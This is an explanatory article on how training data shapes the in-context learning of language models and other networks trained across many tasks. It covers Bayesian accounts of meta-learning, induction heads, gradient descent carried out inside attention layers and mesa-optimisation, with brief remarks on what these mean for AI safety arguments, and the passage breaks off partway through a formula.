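# Learned learning algorithms: how training data shapes the way a model learns, and what that means for AI safety arguments

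## Learners, data and learning from a prompt

A learned learning algorithm is a procedure for learning that a machine-learning model acquires during training, rather than one a programmer wrote. The best-known examples are in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train such a model to predict text and then freeze it, but the frozen model can still learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The procedure it uses to do this formed during training, so how the model learns from a prompt depends in part on the training text.

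Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the study of systems trained across many tasks so that they learn how to learn new ones. The field is decades older than language models. It matters to AI safety because several familiar safety arguments treat a learner and the data it learns from as separate.

### Learning algorithms and inductive bias

In the standard definition, a learning algorithm is a function from data sets to predictors. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives this definition for supervised learning, where the data are pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The algorithm A takes a fixed data set D and returns a predictor A(D), which estimates the whole underlying function, including its outputs for inputs that are not in D.

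Data alone cannot settle what a learner should predict for inputs it has not seen. Consider functions that take two binary digits and return one, such as AND, which returns 1 only when both digits are 1. There are four possible inputs and therefore sixteen such functions. Suppose the data show that 00, 01 and 10 all return 0. Two of the sixteen functions fit, AND and the function that always returns 0, and they disagree about 11, the only input left to predict. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one explanation over another when both fit the data. It could be a preference for shorter formulas, or just the order in which the algorithm tries explanations.

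Every learning algorithm needs a bias. If all sixteen functions are equally likely, every algorithm gets the missing case right half the time. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, generalise this point and have encouraged the sceptical conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally unjustified. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues against that conclusion. The sceptical argument assumes that an algorithm takes in only data, but many standard algorithms also take in a model (a class of hypotheses to choose from, such as all straight lines), which carries the bias. It is then fair to expect the algorithm to do as well as possible relative to the model it was given.

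This two-input view is close to how people in the field usually picture their work, with people designing the learner and the data coming from the world. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025), a doctoral thesis on meta-learning, describes a field that still relies heavily on human-designed parts and on researchers' skill at choosing inductive biases. For a neural network, the main parts are the architecture (the wiring plan), the loss function (the score for how wrong a prediction is) and the optimiser (the routine that adjusts the network to lower that score). Together they make up the outer learner, which turns a training set into a trained model. On the usual view, an inspector can read the code to see how the learner will generalise and separately examine the data set to see what it will generalise from, and a developer can change one without changing the other.

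### What a language model is made of

A language model is trained on text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). In next-token prediction, the training task, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The optimiser then changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion weights. In-weights learning is a change in behaviour that training stores in the weights. A model's knowledge of French and chemistry comes mostly from in-weights learning.

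The context is everything the model reads in one run, including instructions, examples, documents, tool results and its own earlier output. GPT-3's context could hold up to 2,048 tokens.

The usual architecture is the transformer, a stack of alternating attention and MLP layers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activations or hidden state, which every layer updates. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to that relevance. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) layer then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

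Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a deployed language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. They say the model's knowledge is either in the current context or in MLP weights set before the end of training, and that the context does not change those weights. This division is a little too simple, since attention layers also have frozen weights and MLP layers also process the context. The comparison still holds, because a model loses what it learned from a prompt by the next run unless someone puts it into the context again.

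### A prompt as a small data set

Suppose a user types these four lines and leaves the model to continue the last one:

```
lamp -> pamlo
frog -> grofo
desk -> kesdo
bird ->
```

The rule is to swap the first and last letters and add an *o*, so the right continuation is *dirbo*. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on similar puzzles, such as removing random symbols from the middle of a word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, and rose more steeply in larger models.

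As the model reads the four lines, its activations change but its weights do not. Attention at the last line can draw on the three lines before it, so the hidden state there differs from what it would be if *bird* appeared alone. This is in-context learning, which means improvement on a task because of material in the context, with no change to the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likens the examples to temporary training data and the forward pass (one sweep of computation through the layers) to a learning procedure for the task.

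A model with frozen weights computes T<sub>θ</sub>(C, x), where θ is the weights, C is the examples in the context and x is the query. With θ and C fixed, this function of x is a predictor, and changing the examples in C gives a different predictor. The frozen model therefore maps small data sets to predictors, which is enough to meet the definition of a learning algorithm. This map is the inner learner, the procedure a trained network applies to the material in its context to make better predictions or choices. The training algorithm A produced the weights from the training data D, θ = A(D), so D helped shape the inner learner.

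Inner learners have inductive biases too. The three examples all use four-letter words, so they fit two rules equally well. One rule swaps the first and last letters, the other swaps the first and fourth, and both then add an *o*. If the query is *bread* instead of *bird*, the first rule gives *dreabo* and the second gives *arebdo*. Most readers will find the first rule more natural. A language model may well favour it too, but nobody wrote a preference about last letters into the architecture or the loss. The preference most likely comes from the training text, which was written by people who find such rules natural.

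### From designed tasks to ordinary text

The idea of a system that improves its own way of learning goes back at least to Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*. Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms captures what learning is, so a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. The thesis mainly proposed a research programme, and he conceded in the abstract that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that his computers fell well short of what the approach would need.

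Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) built a more modest working system. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, they trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry signals forward from each step to the next. Every training sequence came from one function, and the function differed from sequence to sequence. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous input, and it had to output the answer to the new one. (The experimenters held back the current answer because the network could simply have copied it.) Memorising any single function in the weights was useless, so to score well the network had to work out, within each sequence, which function the examples came from.

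When a new function began, the network's error jumped and then fell within a few steps. One network, with 5,373 weights, learned to approximate quadratic functions of two variables after about 35 examples. The length of the training sequences affected how quickly and how exactly a network learned. On a simpler family of functions, a network trained on 64 examples per function needed about 10 steps to learn a new one, while the same architecture trained on 1,000 examples per function needed about 50 but learned more exactly. Early mistakes counted for less of the total score in longer sequences, so training put less pressure on the network to learn quickly.

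*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), a companion paper on the same experiments, describes meta-learning in a way that fits language models surprisingly well. A recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very inefficient one, and ordinary training can improve it. Meta-learning differs from ordinary learning in its training data, which contain examples of many functions instead of one and so can teach the network to learn functions. The architecture also mattered, as only one of those the group tried succeeded at the task: the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has special cells for holding information over many steps.

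Brown and colleagues applied this vocabulary to language models in 2020. They described training on text as the outer loop of a meta-learning process and in-context learning as the inner loop. They noted the resemblance to the 2001 network, which also adapts through its activations while its weights stay fixed. They mainly tested few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes several examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, GPT-3's scores rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't. In one informal trial, they gave the model a definition of an invented word, such as "Gigamuru" for a Japanese musical instrument, and it used the word correctly in a sentence.

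Better scores with examples in the prompt do not necessarily mean that a model has learned a new task from them. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 already scored 64.3% with only an instruction. It scored 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. A few sample questions cannot supply the facts needed to answer other questions, so they presumably helped in some other way, perhaps by showing the form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues used "meta-learning" to cover both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising one from training, and they left open how much of each GPT-3 was doing.

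The 2001 network and GPT-3 also acquired their inner learners differently. Hochreiter and colleagues wanted a network that learns, so they picked a family of functions, used one function for each sequence and gave the network the previous answers as input. This approach, in which designers set up the tasks, is called explicit meta-learning, and researchers still use it. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) trains a network on designed sequences of tasks and compares it with a control network that gets the same training signal without the division into episodes. This separates the effect of having to learn how to learn from the effect of exposure to the tasks alone.

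GPT-3's training data was not arranged in this way, but Brown and colleagues suggest that text, at sufficient scale, already contains a broad "natural" distribution of tasks. For example, the first ten entries in a bilingual glossary help to predict the eleventh, the upper rows of a table help to predict the lower ones, and the early pages of a story help to predict how a hero with a peculiar way of talking will speak later. Training favours models that use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part better. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, a review of how neural networks learn to combine familiar parts in new ways, likewise treat training on text as a kind of meta-learning.

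Deliberate design may add little to this unplanned kind of learning. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) reports an attempt to learn an explicit instruction for adapting a frozen language model to individual users, compared with methods that just place some of the user's own examples in the context. The result was negative, and one explanation the paper offers is that the learned instruction added little to the adaptation the model already performed unaided. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one method on one problem.

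Kirsch arranges meta-learning methods along a range. At one end, people write most of the inner learner themselves, for example by prescribing gradient descent and leaving only the starting weights to training. At the other end, a general-purpose network has to get its learning procedure from the distribution of training data. Language models are near the second end. Behrouz and colleagues doubt that the inner and outer learners are different kinds of thing, and regard training itself as in-context learning with the whole training set as the context. Even if they are right, the two still differ in practice, because developers choose the outer learner and can read its code, whereas the inner learner exists only as a pattern in the weights. Hochreiter and colleagues had already remarked in a footnote that one cannot, in general, separate the model from the learning algorithm encoded in such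 a network.

If training data partly determines how a model learns, some safety conclusions that treat the data and the learner as separate may not hold. A developer who removes dangerous material from a training set controls what the model reads, but may do much less to limit what it can learn later from a prompt. An evaluator who tests a frozen model is testing something that still learns within each run. Anyone who predicts a model's goals from its training process has to decide whether to reason from the inductive bias of the optimiser or from that of the model it produced.

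## How training on many tasks produces a learning rule

The 2001 network of Hochreiter and colleagues was trained on many functions and became able to learn new ones. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out a short mathematical argument that explains why this should happen and predicts how the learned procedure will behave. The argument applies to networks that predict sequences from many hidden tasks. Such a network does best if it acts as a learner, and the mix of tasks in the training data determines what kind of learner.

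### Predicting without knowing the task

Suppose the training data are sequences of coin flips. To make each sequence, a program picks a coin at random and flips it several times. The coins differ in bias (the probability of heads), and the network is given only the flips. After each flip, it must output a probability that the next flip will be heads.

The training score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8 and 3.0 if it was 0.05.

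If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally common, about 5,000 of 20,000 training sequences begin with three heads, and about 4,000 of those continue with a fourth. The network's input is identical in all 5,000 cases, so it has to give the same probability of heads, p, each time. Its average loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. An answer of 0.5 would raise the loss from 0.50 to 0.69, and an overconfident 0.95 would raise it to 0.64.

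A statistician using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, would also answer 0.8. The network doesn't need the formula, because coins that favour heads produce three heads in a row more often and so account for most of the 5,000 sequences. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, which leaves the network with the simpler task of matching frequencies.

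The same reasoning works for any set of tasks. Let τ stand for a task, s for the sequence so far and y for the next item. The prediction with the lowest expected log loss is

P(y | s) = Σ<sub>τ</sub> P(τ | s) · P(y | τ, s)

Here P(y | τ, s) is the probability that task τ produces y after s. P(τ | s), the posterior probability of the task, is the share of training sequences beginning with s that came from τ. The sign Σ<sub>τ</sub> means adding up over all tasks. The best predictor is therefore an average of one predictor per task, with each task counted according to its share. Its technical name is the posterior predictive distribution. Bayes' rule gives the shares:

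P(τ | s) = P(τ) · P(s | τ) / P(s)

P(τ), the prior, is how common the task is in the training data. P(s | τ) is how likely the task is to produce s, and P(s) is how common s is across all tasks.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard proof that any other predictor does worse on average. A network's expected log loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal distribution and the network's own. This measure of difference is zero only when the two are the same.

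As s gets longer, the shares shift towards the tasks that explain s best, and the optimal prediction shifts with them. A frozen network that predicts optimally has to shift its predictions in the same way, so it behaves as if it were learning which task it faces. This argument covers only the network's outputs, not the circuits that produce them.

The prior is this inner learner's inductive bias. Ortega and colleagues give the example of continuing the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Counting gives 5, but the rule t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives the same four numbers and then 29. P(s | τ) is 1 for both rules, so only P(τ) separates them. If counting were a million times more common than the polynomial in the training data, the best predictor would give 5 a million times the probability of 29.

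The prior also limits the extra loss from having to learn a task. P(s) is a sum over tasks, so it is at least as large as the term P(τ) · P(s | τ). The optimal predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knows the task from the start by at most −log P(τ), however long the sequence is. In base 2, this is about 10 bits for a task that makes up a thousandth of the training sequences and about 20 bits for one that makes up a millionth. For a task that never appears in training, P(τ) is zero, so the bound is infinite and places no limit on the extra loss.

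### The same flips after different training

The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe a population of coins. It has two positive parameters, a and b. Beta(1,1) makes all biases equally common, while Beta(50,50) puts about 95% of coins between 0.4 and 0.6. After h heads in n flips of a coin from Beta(a,b), the posterior is another Beta distribution, with parameters a + h and b + n − h. Its average gives the optimal prediction:

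P(heads) = (h + a) / (n + a + b)

The parameters a and b act like counts of heads and tails from before the first flip, so in one sense a prior summarises earlier data.

After three heads in three flips, the optimal probability of heads on the next flip is 4/5, or 0.80, if the training coins' biases follow Beta(1,1), but only 53/103, or about 0.51, if they follow Beta(50,50). If instead half the training coins have a bias of 0.1 and half have a bias of 0.9, three heads have a probability of 0.001 with a 0.1 coin and 0.729 with a 0.9 coin. The probability that the coin is a 0.9 coin therefore rises from 50% to about 99.9%, and the prediction is about 0.90. The table gives the optimal probability of heads for each training set and several contexts.

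| Coins in training | No flips yet | Three heads | Two heads, one tail | 60 heads in 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The architecture, loss function and optimiser can be the same in every row, and the context is the same within each column, so only the training data differ. The three predictors give the same answer before they see any flips, and their answers differ only after they have seen some.

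The last column shows what a coin with a true bias of 0.6 might produce. The Beta(1,1) learner has reached the right value, and the Beta(50,50) learner is moving toward it. The learner trained on only two kinds of coin predicts 0.90, and more flips will only make it more certain, because its training included only biases of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.9 fits the evidence better. It can't estimate the bias of a new kind of coin because it has only learned to tell those two apart. Experiments on task diversity can test how varied the training tasks must be before a real network does better.

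### How closely trained networks match the optimum

Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, with 20 memory cells, on sequences of ten flips from coins with every bias equally common. The best predictor for these coins needs to track only the number of heads and the number of tails it has seen. When the researchers plotted the network's internal states in two dimensions, they formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with a position for each pair of counts.

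Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using fourteen kinds of task for which they could calculate the optimal behaviour exactly. In ten of them, an LSTM had to predict the next observation from a random source. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying both against sticking with the one that looks better. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the group trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights.

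On prediction tasks, the researchers fed the same observations to each network and to the exact Bayesian predictor and measured how much their outputs differed. On bandit tasks, they compared total rewards, because several strategies can be equally good. In both cases the trained networks were practically indistinguishable from the optimum. Networks with different starting weights also converged on the same behaviour.

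The networks' internal states matched the Bayesian agent's less closely than their outputs did. The group looked for a mapping from the network's internal states to the agent's that would preserve the outputs, and found a good one. The reverse mapping didn't always work, probably because the networks keep distinctions that the task doesn't require. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same evidence about a coin, and the optimal agent ends up in the same state after both. A network may end up in different states, because the loss doesn't reward it for merging them.

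Ortega and Genewein worked on both the 2019 theory and the 2020 tests, so evidence from another group is useful. In *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2025) trained transformers on three families of classification tasks, each with a different known best algorithm. One compares a new item with every example, another compares it with the average of each class, and a third compresses the examples into a single summary. A transformer trained on any one family drew nearly the same boundaries between classes as the best algorithm for that family. A transformer trained on all three performed about as well as each specialist, but Wu and colleagues could not identify the algorithm it had learned. They also found that its performance depended on the distribution of the inputs.

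If training data fix the prior, they should also limit what a prompt can do. Genewein and colleagues tested this on transformers and LSTMs trained on coins of every bias. They tried to adapt the networks to an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, either by putting a short prefix before the flips or by changing the weights. No prefix produced optimal predictions, but fully retraining the weights did. The prefixes failed because, under the Beta formula, any sequence of flips starting from Beta(1,1) leads to a posterior with at most one peak, and the mixture needs two. A prompt can therefore change the network's estimate of the current coin's bias, but it cannot make the network predict as if only two biases were possible.

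The limit held even for soft prompts, which are prefixes of tuned numerical vectors instead of actual heads and tails. For a single coin with bias 0.2, though, a soft prompt of six vectors made the trained networks' predictions optimal, which none of the 64 possible sequences of six flips did. A soft prompt even brought an untrained transformer's coin predictions close to optimal, though they got worse quickly after 50 flips, the length used for tuning. The same method barely worked on an untrained LSTM, so the architecture also affects what is easy to learn.

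### From coins to prompts

In all these experiments someone designed the tasks, but nobody divides a language model's training text into tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can still arise, even from a single endless stream of data. A predictor with limited memory will keep returning to the same memory state. Each return is like the start of a new sequence, and the hidden condition of the data source, which may differ each time, acts as the task. They call this spontaneous meta-learning and warn that designers cannot easily control what the system learns to learn. They consider its possible undesirable effects an open problem in AI safety.

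Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the Bayesian argument to text by supposing that each document has a hidden concept. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts the end of a document well has to work out from the beginning what kind of document it is. Now suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The same kind of inference makes "Polish" the likely next word. In the formula, concepts take the place of tasks:

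p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The integral replaces the earlier sum when the concepts form a continuous range. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) calls this account a prominent theory of why next-token training produces in-context learning. The hidden variable might be a writing style or the parameters of a regression problem, as long as the context gives evidence about it and knowing it helps with later predictions.

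A list of examples is improbable under the training distribution, however, because an ordinary biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the right concept from such a prompt. In their setup, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each one, and the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. Each example in a prompt adds evidence for the right concept, but each join between examples can add a limited amount of misleading evidence. If every example adds more useful evidence than its join adds misleading evidence, the relative weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the top prediction becomes the correct one. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. The proof assumes that the model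 has fitted its training distribution exactly and that the right concept was among those in training.

They then trained small transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 artificial documents with this structure, containing about 10 million tokens and based on five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples in the prompt. When the training text had only one concept, extra examples no longer helped, as the theory predicts, because the model had no concept to infer. In-context learning also failed when the transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompts used concepts absent from training. These experiments are good tests of whether hidden concepts can produce in-context learning, but they are weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers generated the text to fit the theory's assumptions and real text may have a different structure.

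### Where trained models can fall short

The derivation describes the lowest possible loss. Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training reaches this loss, and list the architecture, optimiser, memory capacity and tasks as possible obstacles. Coin flips are an easy case because their order doesn't matter, so the roughly one million possible sequences of 20 flips reduce to 21 possible counts of heads. For tasks without such regularities, the number of cases a network has to handle can grow exponentially with sequence length.

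*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on the shortfall for an idealised transformer, based on the number of training tasks and the number of examples of each. If the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks, the bound gains another term that depends on how far apart the two distributions are. The bounds hold under certain conditions, and the actual shortfall may be smaller.

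A low loss on ordinary documents also doesn't seem to guarantee that a model will learn well from prompts. Training minimises the average loss over training sequences, so a large error on a rare kind of sequence hardly affects it. Xie and colleagues themselves say that prompts made of unrelated examples are rare. In their experiments with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM had almost the same loss on held-out text (1.33 and 1.35), but with 64 examples in the prompt, the transformer's accuracy was about 85% and the LSTM's was about 96%.

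Shuffling the examples can test a model for Bayesian consistency. If the examples are independent draws from one task, P(s | τ) is a product of one factor per example, so their order doesn't affect it. A Bayesian learner that treats them this way must give the same answer for every order. Xie and colleagues tested a 4-layer transformer on ten sets of four examples, with each set in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy varied by 10–40% between orders of the same set. They note that Zhao and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in GPT-3 in 2021.

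So neither model behaves like a Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent. Each may still match the best predictor for its own training data. Order carries information in ordinary text and in Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, so the best predictor for such data may itself depend on order. For coin flips, researchers can calculate the best predictor and measure how far a model departs from it. They can't do that for GPT-3, because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in its training text. Genewein and colleagues accept that limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs may keep large models from reaching the Bayesian ideal, but they expect models to approach it as they improve.

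Even a model that reached the optimum might not behave as its developers would like. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are ambiguity-neutral, which means they act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they should be. For example, the learner trained only on coins with biases of 0.1 and 0.9 is optimal for its training data, but after 100 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.6, it is almost certain of the wrong bias. The paper proposes changes to meta-training to make agents respond to such gaps in their knowledge, and reports that the resulting agents became sensitive to ambiguity in simple decision experiments.

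## What the learned rule computes inside a transformer

The Bayesian argument describes what an ideal predictor outputs, but not how a network with fixed weights could compute it. Researchers have proposed several ways a transformer could do this and found some of them in trained models. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial data, and researchers disagree about how well it applies to large language models.

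All the mechanisms rely on attention. At each position, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It then gives each earlier position a score by multiplying the matching entries of the current position's query and the earlier position's key, and adding up the results. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its position's score. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Most layers do several of these calculations in parallel, and each one is called an attention head.

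### Induction heads

Suppose a story introduces a character as Orla Fenwick, and a page later the model reads "Orla" again. An induction head lets the model predict "Fenwick", even if the name never appeared in training. This takes two layers. An early layer adds information about the previous token to each position's hidden state, so the position of "Fenwick" records that "Orla" came just before it. At the second "Orla", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches this record, so it gives most of its attention weight to "Fenwick" and copies it into the prediction.

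Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, write the calculation as a weighted average:

prediction = Σ<sub>i</sub> softmax(β · s<sub>i</sub> · s<sub>t</sub>) · s<sub>i+1</sub>

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the list of numbers for the current token, s<sub>i</sub> is the list for an earlier token, and s<sub>i+1</sub> is the list for the token that followed it. The number β sets how much more weight the head gives to closer matches. If two earlier tokens have similarities of 1 and 0.5 to the current one, their weights are 62% and 38% when β is 1. When β is 10, the weights are 99% and 1%, so the head almost exactly copies whatever followed the better match.

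Some of the evidence for induction heads comes from models trained on ordinary text. According to von Oswald and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues showed that the appearance of induction heads during the training of these models correlates strongly with improvements in in-context learning. The correlation leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement the heads cause, especially in deep models, where many other things change at the same time.

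An induction head can learn a new association from one occurrence, but its output is always a mixture of what followed earlier items in the context. Given the input-answer pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the input 3, it can only return something between 2 and 4. To return 6, a network has to infer from the examples that the answer is double the input and apply that rule to 3.

### A gradient step in one attention layer

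Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, can find this rule. Take the model y = wx, which has a single weight w, and measure its error on the two examples by half the sum of the squared mistakes:

L(w) = ½(2 − w)² + ½(4 − 2w)²

One step of gradient descent moves w in the direction that reduces this error:

w<sub>new</sub> = w + η · [(2 − w) · 1 + (4 − 2w) · 2]

The step size η controls how far w moves. If w starts at 0, the bracket is 2 + 8 = 10, so a step size of 0.2 gives a new weight of 2. The prediction for the query 3 is then 6, which is correct.

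An attention layer can get the same answer without changing any weight if it is linear, meaning that it omits the softmax and uses the scores directly. Suppose each example's key is its input, its value is 0.2 times its target, and the query is 3. The scores are 1 · 3 = 3 and 2 · 3 = 6, and the values are 0.4 and 0.8, so the output is 3 · 0.4 + 6 · 0.8 = 6. Gradient descent adds up the products of inputs and targets and then multiplies by 3, whereas the attention layer multiplies by 3 before adding. The order doesn't affect the result, so the layer gets the same answer without computing w.

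Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this for inputs and outputs with any number of dimensions. Their construction also allows a starting weight other than zero, in which case the values carry the starting model's mistakes instead of the raw targets. (They average the error over the examples instead of adding it up, so the same step would have a step size of 0.4 in their notation.)

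The step size is part of the layer's frozen weights, so it stays the same when the inputs get larger. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 4 and the targets are 4 and 8. The rule is still doubling, but the bracket is now 4 · 2 + 8 · 4 = 40, so a step size of 0.2 gives a weight of 8 and an answer of 24 for the query 3, when the correct answer is 6. A single step from zero finds the correct weight only if η is 1 divided by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 1/5 for the first pair of examples and 1/20 for the second. More steps of the same size would move the weight further from 2, first to −16 and then to 56. Training fits the step size to the contexts in the training data, so the inner learner has a built-in assumption about how large its inputs will be.

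The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might produce different ones. To check, the group trained single linear attention layers on random linear tasks, with ten examples per context and inputs of ten numbers between −1 and 1. They tuned the constructed layer's step size on 10,000 tasks, then compared it with each trained layer. The two made almost the same predictions. After correcting for a difference in scale, the researchers could average the two sets of weights and get a layer with the same loss. Both layers also got worse by the same amount on larger inputs. This is better evidence that they compute the same thing than their agreement on familiar tasks, where many methods would give similar answers.

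Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. A single step size works badly when inputs vary a lot in one direction and little in another, because a step that suits one direction is too large or too small for the other. Models with two and five layers matched a variant called GD++, which also rescales the inputs at each step to even out these differences. To match the five-layer model, the researchers had to tune ten numbers, two for each layer. Simple averaging of weights no longer worked for that model, so the evidence about it comes more from its behaviour than from its weights.

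In these experiments, each token contained both an input and its target, which is not how ordinary text works. When a two-layer model received them as separate tokens, its first layer learned to copy neighbouring tokens together, much like the first half of an induction head. The second layer then did the gradient step, and the model matched one step of gradient descent instead of two. The first layer needed softmax to learn this.

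Softmax can also let the step size vary with the context. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, showed that in classification, a softmax attention layer can carry out a form of gradient descent that gives more influence to examples near the query. Its step size shrinks when many examples lie close to the query. In their experiments, trained one-layer softmax models used this solution and did better than linear ones on difficult versions of the task.

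### Building a temporary model of a sequence

The regression experiments trained the network only on its answer to the final query, whereas a language model is trained to predict every next token. For their 2023 study of mesa-optimisation, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict each next step in sequences from artificial systems, in which a hidden rule turns each state into the next. In the simplest systems, the state is a list of numbers and the rule is a matrix that multiplies it. Each sequence has its own matrix.

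With single numbers, a sequence might begin 1, 2, 4, with doubling as the rule. Each item is the correct answer for the one before it, so the sequence already contains the training examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to continue from 4. The researchers' hypothesis is that the transformer fits a temporary model Φ to such pairs by reducing the error

L<sub>t</sub>(Φ) = ½ Σ<sub>i&lt;t</sub> ‖s<sub>i+1</sub> − Φs<sub>i</sub>‖²

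and then applies Φ to the latest item. Φ exists only in the activations, and it changes as the model reads more of the sequence. The group calls this process a mesa-optimiser, a term for a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective. The objective here is only prediction error on the context, and whether such a mechanism has anything like a goal is a separate question.

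The network first has to pair each item with the one before it. In a standard transformer with seven attention layers, the researchers could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position, but not items further back. When they hid part of each state, so that good predictions needed a longer history, the first layer's output contained several past items instead of one.

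The evidence for what happens next is strongest in the simplest models. Single linear attention layers learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly, including a useful starting value for Φ. For deeper linear models, the group found a formula with 16 numbers per attention head that could replace the original 3,200, but it was hard to interpret as an algorithm, so they looked for traces of optimisation in the activations. The correct next item became easier to read out with each layer and as the context got longer, as one would expect if each layer slightly improved the temporary model.

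Standard transformers, with softmax and MLP layers, showed the same traces. As context length grew, their errors fell almost exactly as the theoretical algorithm's did when it ran one step per attention layer. The match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers. It is still weaker evidence than a match in the weights, because a different algorithm could have a similar error curve.

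The researchers also found some evidence that the models were not simply copying. Induction heads need a sharp softmax to pick out one match, but replacing any attention layer after the first with a linear one reduced these models' accuracy only slightly, provided that the states had enough dimensions. Matching also suits this task poorly, since its error grew with the number of dimensions while the error of a fitted linear model barely changed. So in these models, only the first layer seems to do the same job as its counterpart in an induction head.

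A learning rule that forms through next-step prediction can be poorly suited to other tasks. After training, the group gave the transformers regression problems, with inputs and answers alternating in one sequence. Predictions improved with more examples, even though the models had never trained on regression, but they fell short of the best possible. In this format, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) appear as 1, 2, 2, 4, so a first layer that joins every pair of neighbours also produces the false example (2, 2). Error also rose briefly before falling. Large language models sometimes show the same early rise, and the researchers suggest that these false pairs are one cause.

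### Context as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) takes a more general approach that does not depend on linear attention or regression. It shows that when a transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP layer) reads a context, the effect on the block's output is the same as that of a small change to the MLP's weights.

The idea is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose the attention layer outputs 2 for a query on its own and 5 when the context is present, and the MLP begins by multiplying its input by 4. With the context, the result is 4 · 5 = 20. Without it, the block would get the same result if the MLP's weight were 10, because 10 · 2 = 20. The context therefore has the same effect as adding 6 to the weight. For real layers, the formula is

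ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)<sup>T</sup> / ‖A(x)‖²

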